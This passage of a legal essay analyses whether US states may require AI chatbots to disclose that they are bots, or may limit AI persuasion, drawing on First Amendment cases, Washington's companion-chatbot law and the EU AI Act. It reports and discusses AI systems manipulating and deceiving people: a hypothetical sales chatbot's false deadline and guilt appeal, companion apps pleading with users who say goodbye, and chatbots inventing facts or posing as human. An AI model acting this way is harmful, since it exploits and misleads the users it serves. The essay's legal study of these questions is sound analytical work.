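If the judge may not count the audience's interest in information, the notice's usefulness to readers cannot help justify it. She asks only how far the notice interferes with the operator's choice of what to say. She can still let the state punish lies, since neither Baker nor Shiffrin protects manipulative ones.

The outcome then depends on whether companies count as speakers. Courts generally say they do, and the table follows them, though Baker would disagree. In a 1986 case about a power company's newsletter, which Lamo and Calo quote, the Supreme Court held that choosing to speak includes "the choice of what not to say".

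| Setting | Likely result under current law | Result on speaker-centred reasoning alone | What the listener interest adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Survives | Fails, except against chatbots that pose as human | A more lenient test, and a reason to require the notice from honest sellers |
| Companion | Opening notice probably survives; reminders for adults probably fail | Both fail, except against deception | A reason for the opening notice only |
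| Campaign | Probably survives if narrow | Fails, except against deception | Exacting instead of strict scrutiny, and an interest that can satisfy it |
| Anonymous individual | Probably fails | Fails | A reason that *McIntyre* found too weak |

If courts focus on the speaker's rights, a law requiring a retailer's chatbot to disclose that it is an AI faces strict scrutiny, because the state is dictating part of the retailer's sales pitch. The state could punish a retailer whose chatbot claims to be a human sales assistant, but it could not easily require a notice from every chatbot, since banning the false claim would compel less speech. If courts focus on the listener's interest instead, the retailer's wish to stay silent counts for very little, and the state can require the notice even when the chatbot has not claimed to be human. The listener's interest is decisive here only because courts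 have given companies the speakers' rights that Baker would withhold.

The developer of a companion chatbot has a stronger claim as a speaker, because it may have designed a character as a novelist would. A user who writes half of the story has a claim as a speaker too. The user's interest as a listener in knowing what she has chosen gives the state a good reason to require one notice that the companion is an AI. That interest gives almost no support to reminders for an adult who already knows this, and her right to receive the story counts against them.

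The listener interest contributes most in the case of a campaign. A candidate and her staff are people with political convictions, so Baker's theory protects them as firmly as the courts do. Speaker-centred reasoning would let the state punish the use of a chatbot that claims to be a volunteer from the voter's street, but it would not support a general notice requirement. Only the voters' interest in considering who is talking to them lowers the test from strict to exacting scrutiny and gives the state an interest to set against the campaign's speech rights.

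The listener interest doesn't change the result for the teacher. Norton argues that anonymity generally serves speakers at their listeners' expense, but she makes an exception for people who reasonably fear retaliation for exposing misconduct. A teacher who criticises her own school board may fit that exception. If fear of exposure makes her close the account, her readers lose speech they had a right to receive, so listeners have reasons both for and against disclosure.

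### Drafting choices that change the odds

A legislature could try to avoid these differences by requiring the notice from every bot in every setting. Because such a law would not single out commercial or political speech, the state might defend it as a content-neutral rule about the manner of speaking, which would receive intermediate scrutiny. But a law that prescribes words is hard to call content-neutral after *NIFLA*. It would also cover the teacher and the artist. Lamo and Calo say that such a law would need "a sort of Frankenstein's monster of government interests", with a separate justification for each setting. They advise legislators to regulate particular kinds of bots for particular harms, and to consider starting with commercial ones.

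*I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on SB 1001, suggests that California broaden the commercial part of its law so that the law no longer appears to target political content. This would make the law safer in court, but a commercial rule would miss a candidate's chatbot, which usually sells nothing. A separate section for campaigns and political committees would cover it without applying to private individuals. If the statute also says that each section stands alone, a court can strike down the political disclosure requirement and leave the commercial one in force.

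A duty limited to chatbots that a reasonable person could take for human, like Maine's, is also more likely to survive in court than New York's, which extends to users who already know they are talking to an AI. A compromise for companion chatbots would be to require the notice at the start, after a long absence and whenever the user asks, and to add timed reminders only if a trial shows that they help.

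The state should require operators to disclose only that the user is dealing with an AI. Any warning about dependence or children should go in a separate section, supported by its own evidence. Letting operators choose their own wording reduces the burden and helps when a service mixes humans and AI, but it won't make an otherwise invalid duty valid. Colorado offered companies that flexibility, and Martínez answered that the constitutional problem was making them speak at all.

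Any law that applies to pseudonymous accounts must be enforceable without exposing innocent people. Lamo and Calo suggest that a platform or another third party could verify that a human runs an account without revealing her name, and that a state could penalise people who make false reports to silence someone. The statute would have to bind prosecutors to that verification, or they could ignore it and keep demanding a name. For the remaining cases, legislators could borrow from a test that many courts use when someone sues an anonymous critic for defamation. The plaintiff must notify the speaker, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for every part of the claim. The judge then weighs the harm of unmasking the speaker before anyone learns who she is.

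## Whether the law may limit AI persuasion itself

Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a bot does not limit the arguments it can make. A state that thinks disclosure is too weak might want to limit the persuasion itself, by banning certain techniques or keeping the most persuasive systems off the market. The Supreme Court has already rejected the most obvious reasons for doing so.

### Why fear of persuasion is not enough

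In 1974 Congress barred individuals and groups from independently spending more than $1,000 a year to support or oppose a federal candidate, when a full-page advertisement in one big-city newspaper cost almost $7,000. The government defended the limit partly as a way to give citizens a more equal chance of influencing elections. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates, because large gifts can corrupt, but struck down the spending limit. It described restricting some people's speech to "enhance the relative voice of others" as "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Under *Buckley*, a state can't restrict campaign chatbots merely because richer candidates will have better ones.

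The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) concerned an older technology of persuasion. Drug companies send sales representatives, called detailers, to doctors' offices. Pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and detailers used them to decide whom to visit and what to say. Vermont's legislature found that the records let detailers tailor their pitches to each doctor's "styles, preferences, and attitudes". It prohibited using the records for marketing unless the doctor consented.

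The Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Vermont had let almost everyone else use the records, including researchers, journalists and the state itself, which could use them to promote cheaper drugs. Justice Kennedy concluded that the state was burdening one side of a debate. If marketing changed what doctors prescribed, he wrote, "it does so because doctors find it persuasive", and a state may not burden speech for being too persuasive. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the law only withheld data that would have made sales messages better, without stopping anyone from saying anything, so he would have reviewed it as ordinary economic regulation. Had Breyer's view prevailed, states would have much more room to regulate how companies build persuasive AI.

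*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) raised the same problem in one-to-one talk therapy. Colorado cited evidence linking conversion therapy to depression and suicide attempts. The lower courts had applied rational-basis review because they regarded the therapy as professional conduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that all Chiles did was speak, and that calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct. A state may restrict speech closely tied to a crime, or ban outdoor fires even if the ban stops someone from burning a flag. Colorado's law resembled neither, since clients could lawfully pursue the changes they wanted and unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the same advice. The law also let a counsellor help a client accept his sexual orientation but not help him try to change it, so it discriminated by viewpoint.

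Gorsuch thought deferring to professional opinion would be dangerous. In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and under Colorado's reasoning a state could then have silenced counsellors who told gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought states should be able to set standards for medical care even when a professional provides it through speech.

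The decision leaves states some room to regulate. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law based on content but not on viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question", because courts sometimes relax their scrutiny when a law poses no realistic danger of suppressing ideas. Colorado could not make a therapy chatbot take the state's side on sexual orientation, but a rule that stopped the chatbot from threatening to harm itself when a user logs off would not favour either side of any public debate.

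*Chiles* also relies heavily on each individual's right to decide "how best to speak", a right no chatbot has. But Gorsuch mentioned more than once that the clients wanted the counselling. An adult who asks a chatbot to talk her into giving up alcohol, or into being less cautious about drinking, could likewise argue that she, as the listener, wanted to be persuaded.

### Lies that win something of value

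The best-established way to protect listeners is to punish fraud. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, a lie that federal law made a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Four justices held that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. They reasoned that the government could instead have published a list of medal winners, so that anyone could expose a liar. But they accepted that the government may punish lies told to commit fraud or to "secure moneys or other valuable considerations".

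*Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) was such a case. A firm raised money for a veterans' charity and kept 85 cents of every dollar. Under *Riley*, Illinois could not require fundraisers to disclose such figures unprompted. But the state alleged that callers had told some donors that 90 per cent or more would go to veterans, and the Court unanimously let it sue for fraud. Illinois had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the firm knew the statements were false, intended to mislead donors and did mislead them.

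These requirements are harder to meet when a chatbot makes the false statement than when a person does. If a charity's chatbot invents a figure, perhaps nobody at the charity knew it was false. A state could try to prove that the charity knew its chatbot often invented figures and kept using it anyway, but the Court has never decided whether that would be enough. The insurer would have a weaker defence, because misleading commercial speech has no protection and a state need not prove that the seller knew it was misleading.

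Fraud law does little about political lies, because a chatbot that misstates a candidate's voting record may win a vote but no money. Since *Alvarez*, federal appeals courts have also struck down Ohio and Minnesota laws against false campaign statements. Fraud law does even less about manipulation that involves no falsehood, and a state can't easily extend it. *Chiles* holds that governments may not combine separate traditions, such as the laws against fraud and defamation, into a new and broader category of less protected speech. A legislature therefore can't remove manipulation from First Amendment protection by arguing that it resembles fraud.

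### Pressure in a sales conversation

In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a state need not prove that each client was harmed to ban lawyers from soliciting clients in person. It reasoned that in-person solicitation can press people to answer at once, without time to compare or reflect. Albert Ohralik, an Ohio lawyer, had offered to represent an 18-year-old woman while she was in hospital, in traction after a car crash. He then visited her injured passenger, also 18, with a hidden tape recorder. Both agreed to hire him but soon tried to back out. The Court upheld his suspension.

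Fifteen years later, in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants approaching business clients uninvited. Scott Fane's prospective clients were experienced executives who met him in their own offices and could take their time. The Court added that an accountant, unlike a lawyer, is not trained in the art of persuasion. Florida had no studies, or even anecdotes about Florida accountants, showing that clients felt pressured.

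A sales chatbot resembles both the lawyer in *Ohralik* and the accountant in *Edenfield v. Fane*. A company can train it specifically to persuade, and it answers instantly and never tires. But the customer of Emma, the sales chatbot, came to the website for a quote, can close the window and can reread everything Emma wrote. A chatbot also leaves a transcript, while the Court in *Ohralik* worried that nobody could check what a lawyer said at a bedside. A general ban on Emma's pitches would probably fail, as Florida's ban on in-person solicitation by accountants did. A ban on unsolicited AI voice calls to people who have just lost a relative would have a much better chance. In 1995 the Court let Florida bar lawyers from writing to accident victims for 30 days after the accident, after the state bar produced a 106-page summary of a two-year study.

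A handful of complaints would not be enough to justify limiting AI persuasion. Vermont argued in *Sorrell* that some doctors felt coerced and harassed by drug company sales representatives. Justice Kennedy doubted that the feelings of "a few" could justify a broad rule, and pointed out that doctors could tell their receptionists to turn the representatives away.

The argument from pressure also applies only to commercial speech. The Court ruled for Edna Primus on the same day it decided *Ohralik*. Primus was a lawyer who had written to a woman offering her free representation by the American Civil Liberties Union. Because she was advancing a cause rather than seeking fees, South Carolina had to show actual misconduct to discipline her. A campaign chatbot that argues insistently for its candidate would get at least as much protection.

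### Listeners who have said no

Under a federal law, anyone who receives an advertisement she finds sexually provocative can have the Post Office order the sender to stop mailing her. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970) because the householder alone decided what was offensive, without review by any official. Chief Justice Burger wrote that "no one has a right to press even 'good' ideas on an unwilling recipient".

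In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the Court upheld a Wisconsin town's ban on picketing aimed at a single home, whatever the picketers' message. Protesters had repeatedly gathered outside the home of a doctor who performed abortions, and the Court upheld the ban because the family inside had no means of avoiding the speech. Someone who opens an app on her own phone is not captive in this sense, even if she finds the app hard to stop using.

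*Rowan* is more useful, because it supports requiring chatbots to stop selling, campaigning or pleading when the user tells them to. In *Sorrell*, the Court endorsed this approach in principle but required the choice to be a real one. Vermont's doctors could either let everyone use their prescribing records or keep them only from marketers, and Kennedy called that choice "contrived". A law that let users block a chatbot's political appeals but not its public health advice would face the same objection.

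A refusal rule helps only users who refuse. A user who has become attached to an AI companion, and spends more on it than she can afford, may never tell it to stop.

### Children

States have more power to protect children, but less than many legislators assume. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that prohibited the sale of violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia wrote that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". The studies California cited showed a correlation between violent games and small increases in aggression, and one of the researchers had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. Scalia also rejected the argument that games should be treated differently because they are interactive.

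*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) does not undo that ruling. Texas won because the First Amendment has never protected children's access to material that is obscene for them, and the age checks only incidentally burdened adults. The precedent would help a state keep sexual role-play away from minors, but it would be little help against an AI companion that flatters a 15-year-old, because courts have no tradition of treating flattery as unprotected speech.

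Ohio requires children under 16 to get a parent's consent before they open social media accounts. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) upheld the law under the strictest test by two votes to one. Judge Eric Clay called the consent rule a "marginal burden" aimed at children's unsupervised agreement to the terms of platforms that "take advantage of and harm them", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* (2026).

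*Yost* also limits companies' use of the listener argument. According to internetcases, the court did not let NetChoice assert young users' rights because its members' commercial interest in keeping minors engaged conflicted with the minors' welfare. A companion chatbot company that invoked its users' rights, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*, could face the same objection. But the two judges in the majority wrote separately, which makes the reasoning less authoritative. *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) calls the outcome an unusual setback for NetChoice.

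Judges elsewhere have been less receptive. A federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on minors' use of social media in February 2026 (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). An Arkansas law came closer to banning manipulation by barring platforms from using features they know can have harmful effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a judge blocked it for prohibiting a substantial amount of protected speech. A limit on persuasion would have to resemble the Arkansas law, which regulated what platforms did to people already using them, rather than Ohio's, which regulated how children joined.

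### What counts as manipulation

A ban on manipulative AI has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and the main theories do this differently. Suppose a father asks Emma for a quote. Emma accurately describes what his death would cost his children, then falsely says that the price will rise at midnight. When he asks for time to think, Emma says it will be heartbroken if he leaves his family unprotected.

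The philosopher T. M. Scanlon first proposed a principle that would protect almost all of this persuasion. *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) argues that a state may not restrict speech on the ground that it gives listeners false beliefs, or that it leads them to do harm by convincing them that a harmful act is worth doing. People who regard themselves as autonomous would not let the state make those judgements for them. Scanlon later thought the principle too strong, partly because it would rule out sensible controls on deceptive advertising. *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979) instead weighs the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders. Audiences need a good environment for forming their beliefs and desires, and speech damages it when, like subliminal advertising, it influences them in ways that bypass their ability to consider relevant reasons. This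 later view would allow the state to regulate the false deadline, but it gives no such ground for regulating the appeal to the children's needs, which are a good reason to buy life insurance even if thinking about them upsets the father.

David Strauss, a constitutional scholar, defended a narrower rule in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991). Under his "persuasion principle", the government may not suppress speech because it is likely to persuade people to do something harmful, where persuasion means appealing in some sense to reason. The principle doesn't cover lies, because a liar takes control of the listener's reasoning for the liar's own ends. Strauss argues that a government does the same when it hides a persuasive argument from citizens. The principle gives strong protection to the remark about the children and none to the false deadline. Emma's heartbreak is harder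 to classify, because the father might treat it as a reason, but it is a poor one if Emma feels nothing.

Norton returned to the subject in *Manipulation and the First Amendment* (2021), which treats manipulation as a wrong distinct from coercion and deception. A manipulator covertly exploits a listener's vulnerabilities. Norton is most concerned when the speaker has more information or power than the listener, as sellers often do, and she would let the government intervene in those cases. Such intervention could cover even Emma's true statement, if Emma brought up the children because browsing records marked the father as an anxious parent.

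The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that influence is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflective choice. The word "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree. Sunstein doubts that the law can police manipulation as such, because it takes so many forms, but he thinks the case for intervening grows as the manipulator becomes more selfish and more successful at bypassing deliberation. An insurer that trains a chatbot only to maximise sales is about as selfish as a manipulator can be.

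The theories, including Scanlon's revised view, agree that the state may stop the lie about midnight, which the law already forbids. They disagree about the techniques that existing law does not cover, so they are a poor basis for a statute that simply bans "manipulation".

### Paternalism, vagueness and viewpoint

Critics of such statutes say that they treat adults like children. Kennedy wrote in *Sorrell* that fear of people making bad decisions with truthful information cannot justify burdening speech. Strauss's theory answers this criticism well for lies and for pressure that a listener has refused, since stopping them lets her carry out her own decision. It does not answer it for an adult who knows that her AI companion's declarations of love are simulated and enjoys them anyway. The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*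 argues that Washington's limits on manipulation should cover everyone because many adults are vulnerable too. Many adults are vulnerable, but such a rule would also bind those who are not. Letting each adult turn off emotional appeals would protect some vulnerable adults without deciding for everyone else.

A law is also unconstitutional if it is so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from using eight "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, including "excessive praise". A developer has to guess how often a chatbot may tell a teenager that her poem is good. Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) asked for objective requirements that a company can test.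 The statute narrows the phrase to praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and courts tolerate some breadth. In *Yost*, Judge Alice Batchelder wrote that "a statute is not vague just because it has a wide berth". Still, the criticism is right about praise, though other items on the list are easy to test. For example, an auditor can type "goodbye" a thousand times and count the replies that urge the user to stay.

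The most serious objection is that officials who decide which appeals bypass reason will put their opponents' appeals in that category. Even Washington's list, which nobody seems to have written with politics in mind, is open to this objection. It bars chatbots from encouraging minors to withhold information from their parents but lets them encourage minors to confide in their parents. Suppose a chatbot tells a gay 16-year-old that he need not come out to his family until he feels safe. This advice takes one side of a bitterly contested question, and a company could argue that *Chiles* protects it. Washington could answer that the ban applies only to techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship, which this advice may not do. A court that found this clause unconstitutional could leave the other seven in place, since the statute provides that the rest remains in force if one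 part is struck down.

Legislators can reduce the danger by limiting a ban to sales and companionship, describing the banned behaviour specifically, and requiring proof of injury. Gorsuch distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice suits partly because a patient who sues for malpractice has to show that a breach of duty hurt her. But each of these safeguards lets some manipulation continue.

### Five limits, from easiest to hardest to defend

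| Limit on AI systems | Best support | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false facts in sales | False commercial speech is unprotected | Almost none | Survives |
| No claiming to be human | Lies that win something of value | Fiction that the user asked for | Survives in sales; probably survives elsewhere with an exception for role-play |
| No guilt-based pleas to stay | *Rowan*; the welfare of children | The rule depends on content | Uncertain for minors; weaker for adults unless they choose it |
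| No personal data to tailor political appeals | Privacy | *Sorrell*, and the protection of political speech | Probably fails unless it is part of a general privacy law |
| No system above a set persuasive power | None of the precedents | *Buckley* and *Sorrell* | Almost certainly fails |

A ban on false factual claims in sales would mostly repeat existing law. A state could go further by requiring companies to test sales chatbots for invented claims before using them. It could support this requirement by citing the finding that training a model to persuade tends to make it less accurate. Sellers' vague boasts would remain lawful.

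*Alvarez* is a weaker obstacle to Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human than it looks. The government can expose false claims about medals by publishing a list of winners, but it has no way to list which voices online belong to people. The statute does go too far in one respect, because it requires operators to prevent any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the bot notice. That could include a detective story in which the chatbot, at the user's request, plays a man born in London. A judge could avoid the problem by reading the clause to cover only sincere claims.

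Washington's rule on guilt bars a chatbot from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor says she wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete her account. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the Washington and Oregon laws as a next generation that extends to engagement and design, and *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that California's companion law has no comparable prohibitions. Washington's rule is the most promising new limit on persuasion because it starts from something the user has said she wants and takes no side in public debate.

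Some evidence also supports it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps replied manipulatively to roughly two-fifths of users' goodbyes. In their experiments, such replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. But the participants were adults, and sending a few more messages is a minor injury. After *Brown*, Washington would need evidence that the pleas harm children.

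A rule against using personal data to tailor political appeals would repeat Vermont's mistake of singling out one use of the data, and political speech is more strongly protected than the speech Vermont restricted. The state might also struggle to prove harm, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that personalisation added little to a chatbot's persuasive effect.

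A general privacy law is more promising. It could, for example, bar chatbot companies from using private conversations for anything except running the service unless the user agreed, which would limit political tailoring without mentioning politics. Kennedy wrote that Vermont might have had a stronger case if it had allowed the sale or disclosure of the records only in narrow circumstances. Bhagwat (2012), in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, points out that the Court left open whether a flat restriction on disclosing data would abridge free speech, though it gave broad hints of its views, including its remark that there is a "strong argument" that the prescribing records are themselves speech. Before *Sorrell*, one federal appeals court had upheld laws like Vermont's in Maine and New Hampshire as regulations of conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.*.

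Finally, a state might measure how far each system shifts opinions and ban those above a threshold. The law would restrict speech because it persuades, which *Sorrell* forbids. Applying the threshold equally to every viewpoint would not save the law, since the Court held in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) that listeners' reaction is not a content-neutral basis for regulation. The ban would also heavily affect accurate systems, because AI persuades largely by supplying more information.

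A legislature could instead require chatbots to reply at a human pace, which removed much of their advantage over skilled debaters in one experiment. The rule would be content-neutral. But Kennedy said that if a government required two years' notice for every parade in order to stop a demonstration, that purpose would make even this neutral rule unconstitutional. The state would therefore need a reason other than limiting persuasion to slow chatbots down, such as preventing them from flooding a public consultation.

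### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and it must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. A companion provision bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

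Article 5 protects adults as well as children and is not confined to commerce. A company can break it without intending harm. But the harm requirement makes it narrower than Washington's list in other ways. If Emma's false deadline leads the father to buy a decent policy a day early, Article 5 probably does not apply, though consumer law would. The Act's recitals add that lawful and common commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban is aimed at cases like an AI companion that talks a lonely user into ruinous spending or self-harm.

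An American court would probably apply strict scrutiny to a law copied from Article 5 in a case about politics or companionship. The harm requirement would help the state defend the law, since it resembles the proof of injury in a malpractice suit. The phrase "purposefully manipulative" would be harder to defend, because officials would have to decide what counts as manipulation, and Scanlon, Strauss, Norton and Sunstein disagree about that. European human rights law lets governments restrict speech when the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim, so EU legislators did not have to fit the ban into a historic category such as fraud.

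A separate EU regulation on political tailoring has applied since October 2025. Online political advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data, such as their religion or political opinions, even with consent. The consent rule resembles *Rowan* because each person decides for herself. But it applies only to political advertising, so an American state seeking the same protection would be safer requiring consent for every secondary use of what people tell a chatbot.
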